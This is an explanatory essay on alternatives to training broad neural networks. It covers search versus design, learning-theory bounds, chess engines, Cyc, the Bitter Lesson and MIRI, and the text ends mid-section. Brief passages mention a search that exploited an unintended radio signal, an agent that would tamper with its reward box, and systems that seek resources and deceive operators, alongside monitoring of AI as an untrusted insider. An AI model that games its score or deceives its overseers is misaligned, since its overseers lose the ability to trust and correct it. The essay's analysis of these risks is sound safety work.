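# Can advanced AI be built without unstructured search over broad model classes?

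## Search, design and the range between them

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers choose a general form for the network, a body of examples and a way of scoring performance, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the score is good. The finished network may write software or prove theorems, but nobody decided how it should do so, and an engineer who inspects it sees only the weights.

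People who work on AI safety want to know what a powerful system will do before anyone relies on it, but tests cover only the situations that testers think to try. Most engineers, such as those who build bridges or databases, put together parts they understand and can explain why the whole should work. Researchers have tried for decades to build AI in a similar way, using hand-written knowledge, theories of intelligence, programs made of readable parts, and mathematical proof. Whether any of these approaches could replace the training of very general networks depends on what people can fix in advance and how much they must still leave to automatic search.

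### How training finds a network

Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains machine learning as a search over computer programs, with tic-tac-toe as its first example. A programmer who plays well can write the strategy down, but one who plays badly can write a template instead. The template is a function that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. The programmer lists every way of filling it in and has the resulting players compete. The winner may well beat the programmer, who never had to know the strategy.

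Every machine learning method has the same basic parts as that tournament. The model class is the set of all candidates the procedure could return. The procedure tries candidates on examples or games and scores how well each one does. The optimization algorithm is the rule for moving through the class in search of a high score. In linear regression, the model class is every line y = ax + b, and each choice of a and b gives one candidate. A neural network is a longer formula of the same sort. Cotra's miniature version takes in three numbers, forms two weighted sums of them, replaces any negative sum with zero, and then does the same again to the two results. This formula has ten weights, and each setting of them is a different candidate. The largest networks in regular use in 2021, when she wrote, had hundreds of billions of weights.

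There are too many possible settings of the weights to compare them all, so training adjusts the weights in small steps. It starts with random weights and measures the network's score on a batch of examples. It then calculates how the score would change if each weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Together, these rates of change are the gradient. The procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, then repeats with a new batch. This method, called gradient descent, is better than trying random changes because one calculation gives a good direction for all the weights at once.

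The engineers choose the template, the examples, the score and the rule for taking steps. The rest is arithmetic guided only by the score, so no group of weights has to correspond to an idea that a person could name. The template also rules out very little. By a well-known theorem, a large enough network with the right weights can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, though the theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find those weights. "Unstructured search" means a search over a very general model class like this one, in which people fix little about how the result works inside.

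### Design, and a sorting algorithm that must not fail

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) contrasts this procedure with design, which is how people write software or build a shed. Flint describes design as alternating between construction, in which the builder joins available materials into something that works, and factorization, in which the builder rearranges the result into pieces that each have a short explanation. For example, a programmer who has written long, fiddly code for minimizing a function packages it and notes that it takes a function and a starting point and returns the minimum. Anyone can then use the code without thinking about how it works.

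Flint calls such a piece, together with its explanation, an abstraction layer. He requires the explanation to be simple, meaning that it suits the concepts people already have, and accurate, meaning that people can rely on it without being harmed or surprised. An artifact is comprehensible when its parts are themselves comprehensible and only a limited amount of glue holds them together. A car meets this standard, but a tree still does not after centuries of botany. A network that distinguishes dogs from cats has a good explanation of its outward behavior, which is that it takes in a picture and returns a label, but there is no known way to divide its interior into distinct parts.

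Search, in these terms, is construction without factorization. Flint argues that it produces tangled results because most syntactically valid programs are tangled, so a process that selects on performance alone will almost certainly return a tangled one. Even from a tidy starting point, the next gradient step probably makes the program less tidy. The evidence is more mixed. Flint himself discusses the work of Chris Olah and colleagues, who found that image-recognition networks contain circle detectors built from curve detectors, and dog-head detectors built from detectors for eyes, snout and fur. Search can evidently produce parts, but it doesn't explain how they work, and recovering even these few took years.

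Flint's main example is a programmer who needs to sort lists of integers, has never heard of sorting algorithms, and knows that a single wrong output will kill many people. The programmer is well placed to train a network, knowing exactly what a sorted list is and which inputs are possible, and having unlimited free examples with no errors. But even if the network passed every test, there would be no evidence that it worked on longer lists or larger integers than those tested. To trust the network, Flint would take it apart, write pseudocode for each fragment he understood, and check whether the pseudocode added up to a correct sorting method. He would be working hard to reconstruct an explanation that a designer has from the start.

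Insertion sort, a hand-written textbook algorithm, takes numbers one at a time and slides each into its place among those already in order. A single number is in order by itself, and each insertion keeps the ordered part in order, so the whole list is in order when the numbers run out, whatever its length. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing can do.

The sorting example favors design because sorting has an exact definition and a known solution, while most of what people want from AI has neither. Flint acknowledges that when he wrote, nobody knew how to design a program that told cats from dogs, though training one was routine. Few uses require zero errors, and many designed things are also incomprehensible. Flint describes software that was built by construction alone but grew until its own engineers had to rely on trial and error. The example still shows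 where justified confidence that a program works in all cases can come from, and why a test record cannot provide it.

### Where structure can enter

Practical systems mostly fall somewhere between the trained sorter and the hand-written one, because people can impose structure at several different places.

One way to limit the search is to restrict the model class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, as the classic example. Its designers began with a network in which every input connects to every unit, deleted most of the connections, and made the remaining ones share weights so that the same small detector runs at every position in the image. Gradient descent still sets the weights, but it can no longer produce a network that applies different rules to the left and right halves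 of an image. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint reviews, restricts the class much further. She searches over short chains of if-then rules (if the person is under 21 and male, predict an arrest, and so on), and anyone can read the resulting model. She argues that a finite set of data leaves many models nearly tied for best, and that one of them will usually be readable. However, her approach to images still uses convolutional layers that nobody can read.

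Structure can also go into the training objective, as a penalty on unwanted solutions. Wilson fits curves with a fifteenth-order polynomial and penalizes higher powers more heavily, so the fit stays close to a straight line unless the data require a curve. In his tests it did as well as or better than a plain quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-order polynomial at every size of dataset. But a penalty can fail to impose the intended structure. Mike Wu and colleagues trained medical networks with a penalty that pushed their predictions towards those of a simple decision tree, which doctors could then read. On one task, the network and the tree agreed on 85 to 90 percent of cases. Flint objects that the penalty shaped the network's outputs but not its inner workings, so the tree is useless in the cases where the two disagree.

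A third place for design is the system's division into parts. A builder can train several networks, each for a narrow job, and connect them with ordinary code. People can then inspect the connections even if each network is opaque. They can also prescribe the run-time procedure, which is the series of steps the finished system follows whenever someone uses it. For example, they might require it to propose several moves, work out the consequences of each and choose among them, however it generates the proposals.

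Finally, developers can leave the trained network as it is and put all the structure outside it, in checks on its outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, includes "shields" that verify whether an AI system's actions are safe. It also includes monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

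Wilson thinks hard limits on the model class are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He points to research in which a preference for a symmetry often did as well as building the symmetry in when the data had it exactly, and did much better when the data had it only approximately. This is a strong argument for preferences where capability is concerned, but hard limits can be better for safety. A restriction rules out a bad candidate entirely, while a penalty only lowers its score, and a large enough gain in score can outweigh the penalty.

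### Search during construction and search in use

The word "search" covers two easily confused activities. Construction-time search happens while a program is being built. The tic-tac-toe tournament is an example, since it goes through candidate players until it finds a good one. Run-time search happens each time the finished program is used. For example, a programmer could write a player by hand that, on each turn, examines every possible continuation of the game and picks a move that leads to the best result it can force. This player searches through moves whenever it plays, but building it involves no training or competition between candidate programs, and the programmer can explain every line.

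An AI system built without unstructured search can still search when it runs. It may search for plans, proofs or explanations of data, and much of its usefulness may come from doing so. This also carries a risk, because a planner returns whatever plan scores best under the goal its designers wrote down, and clear code does not protect them if that goal is wrong. A trained network, though itself produced by search, can answer without any explicit search, or it can learn to carry out something like a search inside its weights without anyone having designed it to.

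### What a smaller model class saves

Learning theory makes the benefit of structure precise. Suppose a finite model class H contains |H| rules, one of which is always right. The learner sees m examples, drawn independently from the same source as future cases, and returns any rule that gets all of them right. How large must m be for that rule's error rate to be at most ε, except with some small probability δ?

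A rule with an error rate above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, credits the result to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded this branch of theory.

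If ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner should be 99 percent sure of a rule that is at least 99 percent accurate. For a thousand candidate rules written down by experts, ln|H| is about 6.9 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so roughly 1,150 examples are enough. For a network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, the class has up to 2^16,000,000 members. ln|H| is then about 11.1 million, and the bound is about 1.1 billion examples, nearly a million times as many. Each extra bit needed to single out one member of the class adds about 69 examples to the bound. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) counts parameters in the same way, and its requirement also grows without limit as the precision of each parameter increases.

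Learning is easier when the class contains fewer rules, whether or not people can read them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a small class made up entirely of complicated rules has the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Structure that makes learning easier may therefore not make the learned rule any easier to understand.

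This approach has two limitations. First, the derivation assumed that the class contains a perfect rule. If the best of the experts' thousand rules is wrong a fifth of the time, more examples will not improve it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a related bound without that assumption, but it requires about 61,000 examples, and these only provide an estimate of every rule's error rate to within one percentage point. Second, Sterkenburg and colleagues note that choosing a good class depends on informal knowledge of the subject, and that people turn to machine learning largely where such knowledge is thin. A small class does have one advantage for safety. With enough examples, a rule's performance in training is a reliable guide to its performance afterwards, so a builder who chose a bad class will probably find out.

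The other problem is that real networks need far fewer than a billion examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for image recognition, holds 60,000 pictures, and networks with far more weights than training examples do well on data of this kind. A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues analyse, makes it hard to believe that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of the class. If it did, the bound would be counting models that training never finds. Zhang's group replaced the labels on training images with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks still fitted them almost perfectly, but failed on new images. Given the true labels, the same networks fitted those and also did well on new images. They kept most of that accuracy when the experimenters switched off the usual penalties and other devices against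 overfitting.

Many settings of the weights must therefore fit any set of examples. Some of these would be useless on the next example, but training tends to find one that is useful. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Theorists can say exactly what this bias is in simple cases. For linear models with at least as many adjustable numbers as examples, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit whose weights are smallest overall. Researchers disagree about what the bias is in large networks.

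Wilson holds that decades-old theory already covers generalization in neural networks. One assigns each rule h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the bound. If all the weights are equal, the two terms are the same. If the weights favour networks that compress into a small file, the bound is tighter for networks with a smaller compressed size, and Wilson cites guarantees obtained this way for models with billions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues are unpersuaded by the wider claim that networks generalize because training favours "simple" solutions. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to that of a class, to success on new data. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, but it gives a useful guarantee only for a network that has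 already turned out to be both accurate on its examples and compressible. It does not explain why gradient descent keeps finding such networks, which remains an open question.

The people who wrote the thousand rules can say what they excluded and why, but much of what training excludes is ruled out by a preference that nobody chose and that theorists cannot yet state for the networks in use. This preference has been very good for capability. We cannot infer from the bound whether the preference also favours networks that behave as their makers intend in situations unlike the training examples, because the bound assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones.

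### Competing, and being safer

A structured method must do two things to replace unstructured search, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

An alternative to search has to be capable enough, at a tolerable cost, for people to use it. The history of AI gives reason for caution, since Richard Sutton argues from it in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more computing power end up beating built-in human knowledge. The alternative also has to arrive soon enough. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They consider it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they plan around models trained by gradient descent and favour measures that fit easily into current practice. Flint raised the same concern in 2020, arguing that search speeds up with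 every increase in computing power while design moves at the pace of human thought. He therefore wanted to automate design, rather than only make search trustworthy, as Paul Christiano hoped to, or work out a theory of intelligent agency by hand, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did.

The result also has to be safer, which a tidy diagram can't establish. Judging its safety requires knowing which failures the structure rules out, and whether the evidence resembles the argument that insertion sort is correct or is only a longer list of passed tests. The source of the system's ability matters just as much. If readable code surrounds one large trained network that does all the difficult work, people may understand the code without understanding the part that could hurt them.

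## Knowledge written by hand: chess engines and Cyc

The most direct way to avoid searching over networks is to find out what experts know and write it into the program. Chess programmers did this for decades, then replaced their handwritten knowledge one part at a time, playing tens of thousands of test games to measure each change. The developers of Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic, kept writing by hand for forty years.

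### The two parts of a chess engine

A traditional chess engine consists of a look-ahead and an evaluation. The look-ahead plays out possible sequences of moves to some depth. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each sequence, with higher scores better for White. The engine then works backwards from these scores, using a procedure called minimax. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions White can move to, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest score among those Black can move to.

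*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at roughly 30, so looking ten single moves ahead would mean evaluating 30^10 positions, or about 590 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the engine has established that one of White's moves leads to a score of at least +1 whatever Black does. If it then finds a reply to a second move that leaves White at −3, it can drop the second move at once, because Black can hold White to −3 or lower. If the engine always tried the best moves first, it would need only about 2 × 30^5 evaluations, or 49 million.

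Alpha-beta pruning provably chooses a move of the same value as full minimax would, so this part of an engine can have a correctness argument like the one for insertion sort. Working engines give up some of that certainty for speed by also skipping moves that seem unpromising. The evaluation is less certain still, because an engine can rarely look ahead to the end of the game and has to estimate how good a position is. If it overrates some kind of position, good look-ahead makes matters worse by steering the game towards such positions.

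Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated chess positions with a function that people wrote and mostly tuned by hand. The function scored features that chess players would recognise, such as a rook on the seventh rank. After a first match against Kasparov in 1996 and practice games against other grandmasters, the team raised the number of features from about 6,400 to about 8,000. The machine used 480 custom chess chips, according to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the victory to several factors, including the chips, the parallel computing, a search that looked further ahead along selected lines, and the complex evaluation function. An engineer could find out what any one feature was for, but all 8,000 together must have been hard to keep in mind.

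### How a network replaced the hand-written evaluation

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) kept the rules of chess and a look-ahead but had no hand-written evaluation. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its look-ahead, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions over hundreds of passes. Each pass follows moves that the network rates highly or that earlier passes have rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages the estimate into every position along the path. The engine then favours the move that the most passes went through.

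AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. Its look-ahead generally chose better moves than its neural network could alone, so gradient descent adjusted the network to predict the look-ahead's choices and the result of the game. The improved network then made later look-ahead better. AlphaZero won its match against Stockfish, a leading engine with a hand-written evaluation, although it searched far fewer positions per second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 80,000 for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

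The volunteers who develop the free chess engine Stockfish responded with a compromise. They kept its fast alpha-beta look-ahead and added a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. A typical move changes little of the position, so most of the network's arithmetic can be reused from one position to the next. The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, which they produced with a moderately deep look-ahead. According to Ruoss and colleagues, these evaluations came from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. The network therefore first learned from the heuristics it was about to replace, after look-ahead had improved on them.

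The network entered Stockfish's code on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast test games against the hand-written evaluation, reported in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 63 percent. This corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo points, the standard measure of chess strength, in which a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A second test, with more time and more processing power, gave a lead of 89. According to Stockfish's notes for version 12, the first release with the network, it wins at least ten game pairs against version 11 for every one it loses. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimated gain of 130 points for the whole release. The average gain over the five years before version 14 was about 80 points a year, according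 to Stockfish's notes for that version.

The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for another three years, partly because they hoped it would give them ideas for new network inputs or improvements to the look-ahead. In July 2023 they gave up and deleted it. In NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they described the old code as probably the best of its class and roughly a quarter of the whole program. By then the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, was still up to 27 points stronger than its predecessor.

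This is unusually good evidence about the value of hand-written knowledge, because the developers changed one part of a working system and measured the result. The knowledge was sound and had taken Stockfish to the top of computer chess, but it added almost nothing once a network had learned to do the same job.

Human chess knowledge has since returned in the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 adds inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 points respectively, though both also included other improvements. People now choose some of the network's inputs, and training determines how much each one matters. The source of the training scores has also changed. The scores for the hundreds of billions of positions used to train version 19 come from a network built for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine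 modelled on AlphaZero.

### What stayed designed

Stockfish still chooses its moves with the alpha-beta look-ahead that people designed. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which imply an expected score of about 77 percent for Stockfish against Leela. Such comparisons depend on each engine's hardware, but they don't suggest that Leela's large general network and lighter look-ahead have made Stockfish's specialised design obsolete.

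A good look-ahead can't always make up for a bad evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the position at +7. For over 100 moves its score stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning, but the game was a draw. Leela's network evaluated the position more accurately than Stockfish, whose look-ahead could not reach the end of the game.

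DeepMind's MuZero went further than AlphaZero by learning a substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network divided into three functions. The first turns the current board into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and any reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and an estimate of the outcome, as AlphaZero's network does. Together they form a world model, a representation of how the environment behaves. The designed tree search runs on hidden states instead of real positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

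MuZero succeeded, but its look-ahead is harder to interpret than AlphaZero's. An engineer can set up any position from AlphaZero's look-ahead on a board and see what line of play the program considered. MuZero's hidden states need not correspond to board positions, because training only requires them to yield good predictions of moves, outcomes and rewards. People wrote the look-ahead procedure and understand it, but they can't easily tell what the states it searches through represent.

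Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program that does not look ahead when it plays. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, and trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the 15.3 billion scores. The network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-rated one. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network must have learned something general about chess.

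Several findings suggest that look-ahead still matters. The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. The difference may partly reflect the separate pools of players, but a chess master who looked at its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because it scored many moves at nearly 100 percent and did not follow a plan from one move to the next. The researchers worked around this by consulting Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent. In their tournament, look-ahead raised the rating of Leela's evaluation network from 2418 to 2858 and AlphaZero's from 1992 to 2470. These gains of 440 and 478 points are far larger than what the hand-written evaluation still added to Stockfish when its developers deleted it.

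The network's skill also depended on look-ahead, since scoring its training examples took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. The look-ahead was done while the network was being built instead of during play, and a procedure people could understand was replaced by weights they could not follow. The same happened with Leela's networks, which learn through self-play with look-ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one that plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone.

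### Common sense in formal logic

Common sense lacks the exact rules, agreed result and unlimited practice games that chess has. Douglas Lenat founded the Cyc project in the 1980s because he believed people would have to write common sense down, and his company, Cycorp, spent four decades doing so. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a paper describing and defending the result. Their figures come from the project itself, and they report no measured error rate for Cyc's answers.

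According to Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Cyc's developers started with a simple scheme of objects and properties but soon found that it could not express much of what people say. By the late 1980s they had moved to CycL, a formal language that can make statements about other statements, including what someone hopes or believes. The rule that people love their children looks like this in logical notation:

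(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∧ means "and", so the rule covers every pair in which the first member is a person and a parent of the second.

Lenat and Marcus show how a program combines such rules to work out whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. The program assumes that the answer is no and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child and people love their children, so the person loves this daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and anyone who sees an event knows who did what. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, and people smile when something makes them happy. The person is therefore smiling, which contradicts the assumption, so the program answers yes. If a user asks why, it can show the same steps in stilted but readable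 English and give the origin of every rule.

The logic is sound, but most of the rules are only usually true. A parent watching a child's first step, for example, might be crying. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. Cyc would conclude that a Spaniard from Vitoria mainly speaks Basque, because it gives priority to the more specific argument. Developers also assign each statement to a context, so Cyc can treat Jedi as existing in *Star Wars* but not in reality.

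Cyc's conclusions therefore lack the certainty of the proof that insertion sort works. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If every step held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 37 percent of the time. Cyc does let people inspect the chain and find the weak step, which is valuable if they have the time and expertise.

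### Forty years of entering rules

Cyc's developers worked out what knowledge it needed by reading ordinary sentences and asking what the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the wet head must belong to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. A developer would generalise this to the rule that animals have heads, then add that an animal normally has only one, that it keeps the same one for life, and that two animals do not share one. Software suggested broader versions of a rule and flagged conflicts with existing rules.

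Good generalisations saved Cyc's developers a lot of work. Cyc needs to know that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair of animals. Writing a rule for each pair would take about a hundred million rules, even for just the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The developers instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, by which it assumes that two groups share no members unless one falls within the other.

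Even so, the knowledge base took 2,000 person-years and contains tens of millions of hand-written statements. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the labour alone would cost $200 million. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, because the work lost coherence and the chains of management grew longer.

Reasoning with this knowledge also took a lot of work. A general theorem prover can in principle work with any statements in CycL, but it has to search through possible chains of inference, and a richer language allows many more of them. The developers therefore wrote specialised reasoners for particular kinds of problem. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so that Cyc can immediately determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. There were 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat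 adds in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team had switched it off about a decade earlier, with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc did find practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, researchers took their hypotheses from statistical links between patients' mutations and diseases. Many of these links were spurious, so Cyc looked for a causal chain behind each one, such as a chain from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to the early loss of bone. These chains often predicted something else about the patient, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, so researchers could test the explanation by checking the patient's records.

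But Cyc never became a general AI system. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it handled ordinary language worse than chatbots did, and that it was often too slow. A new application could require more handwork. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. Hand-written inference rules have done better in narrow fields with exact definitions, such as Olympiad geometry, than in Cyc, which was meant to cover everything.

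Lenat and Marcus still defend the approach as more trustworthy. They argue that chatbots learn to produce plausible text, which is often false, and cannot reliably explain where their answers came from. Cyc can show every step and source. They also argue that people seldom write down the most basic facts, such as that cats can breathe, because everyone knows them.

They proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a language model's claims, explain its conclusions and generate true statements for its training, while the language model could translate English into CycL and ease the shortage of human labour. When Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked impressive at first, but it mistakenly represented the date as what touched the object.

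That mistake and the chatbot errors that Lenat and Marcus list come from models of 2023 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do. Lenat and Marcus's demand for an account that people can check does not depend on those errors. But if a language model translates questions for Cyc, it may translate one wrongly. Cyc can then reason flawlessly from a statement that nobody meant, and the full record of its reasoning begins only after the mistake.

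### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that efforts to build human knowledge into AI lose in the long run. He starts from the premise that the cost of computing power keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to overlook this because the power available to them hardly changes during a single project, and over that period adding human knowledge does improve results. He also argues that this knowledge eventually stops helping and can even get in the way, because it complicates a program and makes it harder for general methods to use extra power. Search and learning, by contrast, seem to keep improving as power grows. Sutton concludes that researchers should give AI systems methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered.

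Sutton also gives a reason that does not depend on the price of computing. He thinks the contents of minds, including our ideas about space and objects, are too complex for any simple scheme to capture.

His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The search he credits for Deep Blue's victory is mainly look-ahead, and it worked with about 8,000 features based on human understanding of chess. He is therefore only half right to present the victory as a defeat for researchers who had relied on such understanding.

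Stockfish's later history supports him much better, and most of it happened after he wrote. The hand-written evaluation helped for years, but a learned one overtook it, and attempts to get further gains from the old code failed. Chess is also a favourable case for learning. Built-in knowledge reduces the number of examples a learner needs, as the sample bound in the previous section implies, but that matters little when a program can generate as many games as it needs.

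The record does not support a stronger reading of the essay, on which the most general method should win. Stockfish outranks Leela with a specialised look-ahead and a network tailored to the way chess positions change. Ruoss and colleagues also note that Leela's chess-adapted transformers outperform their own plain transformers of similar size and use less computation. The designs that lasted are those that let an engine do more with each unit of computing power.

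Cyc fits the essay's pattern more closely. More computing power would have let the theorem prover run longer, but people would still have had to write the rules, and adding staff reduced output. By 2023, language models trained on text could discuss far more subjects than Cyc could. Cyc is weaker evidence than the chess tests, because nobody ran a controlled comparison and one company's difficulties may partly reflect its own choices. Its history counts strongly against writing down everything by hand, but only weakly against building in a smaller amount of well-chosen structure.

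The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that learning moves human work elsewhere rather than removing it. Brooks points to convolutional networks, in which people designed the shared detectors, and says that learning the same structure from examples would multiply the resources needed for training. These networks lack the human ability to allow for changes in lighting when judging colour, and Brooks blames this for a case in which one mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. In his view, collecting and labelling enough pictures to fix the problem would build in knowledge just as surely as programming a solution would. He wants any comparison to count all the resources used, including the work of designing networks and preparing data, the electricity and the money.

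Brooks is right about where the human work goes, and Sutton's own essay acknowledges that modern vision networks have convolution built in. Brooks also expected slowing chip progress to make the approach impractical soon. That prediction has held up less well, because companies have kept increasing the computing power behind their largest models, largely by spending more. His argument is also less reassuring about safety than it might seem, because someone who does the skilled work of designing an architecture and choosing the training data may still be unable to say how the finished network reaches its answers.

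Sutton has doubts about whether language models follow his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous computing power but said they also take in a vast amount of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. He argued that a model that learns to imitate people has no goal in the outside world and cannot find out from the results whether it acted well. AlphaZero could find this out after every game, from whether it had won. By then, developers had also begun to train language models on problems with checkable answers, which meets part of his objection where such answers exist.

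Sutton's argument is about capability, and Brooks adds cost, but neither considers the value of being able to explain a system. Stockfish's developers gave up an evaluation whose terms people could read, and their tests measured only the resulting loss of about two Elo points. That was a reasonable trade for a program that only plays chess. The same trade would be harder to justify for a system that acts in the world, but competition would push developers towards it just as strongly. Developers are more likely to keep a structured method under that pressure if, like alpha-beta pruning, it can be completely understood and becomes more useful as computers get faster.

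## Deriving AI from theory: MIRI's new foundations and the white-box transformer

Chess look-ahead, the part of Stockfish that people still fully understand, began as theory. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess by working through the tree of possible games. No machine could finish this, but engineers spent the next 45 years approximating it, and Deep Blue was one result. *MIRI's Approach*, an early statement of method from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this history as a model for AI in general and recommends that researchers first work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then look for a version that runs on real machines.

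MIRI later tried to replace gradient descent with something designed to be understood. More modestly, Yi Ma's group at Berkeley tried to derive a network's architecture from a mathematical objective and let gradient descent set the weights.

### Why MIRI wanted an algorithm it understood

MIRI worried that search finds solutions nobody had in mind. *MIRI's Approach* describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One solution did not use the board's capacitors, which a human designer would have needed. Instead, it used the circuit tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio reception.

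The essay also asks how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers know how to solve an easier problem by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer can treat every program up to some length as a theory of the box, discard those that contradict what it has seen, weight the rest by simplicity, and give whichever answers they predict will score best. It never has to understand the theories, because the box supplies the score. (If the box could be broken, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.)

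Nothing gives the computer a score for diamond, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own theory of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep doing this after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program even for a computer with unlimited computing power, and MIRI took this as a sign that basic concepts were missing.

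If we understood a system's algorithm, we could also explain why it acts as it does. We can say why a minimax chess program moves its rook, because a patient person could choose moves the same way. MIRI's researchers hoped to find a similar idealized procedure for intelligence as a whole. Without one, they saw little reason to believe a powerful system was aligned, meaning that it pursues what people value and has no other goal that would matter much to humanity's future.

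### Christiano's case for working with messy systems

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with MIRI that an unguided search for intelligent systems would probably find some with the wrong goals, that such systems would tend to seek resources and deceive their operators, and that patching one failure would usually lead to another. But he disagreed with MIRI about what researchers should do.

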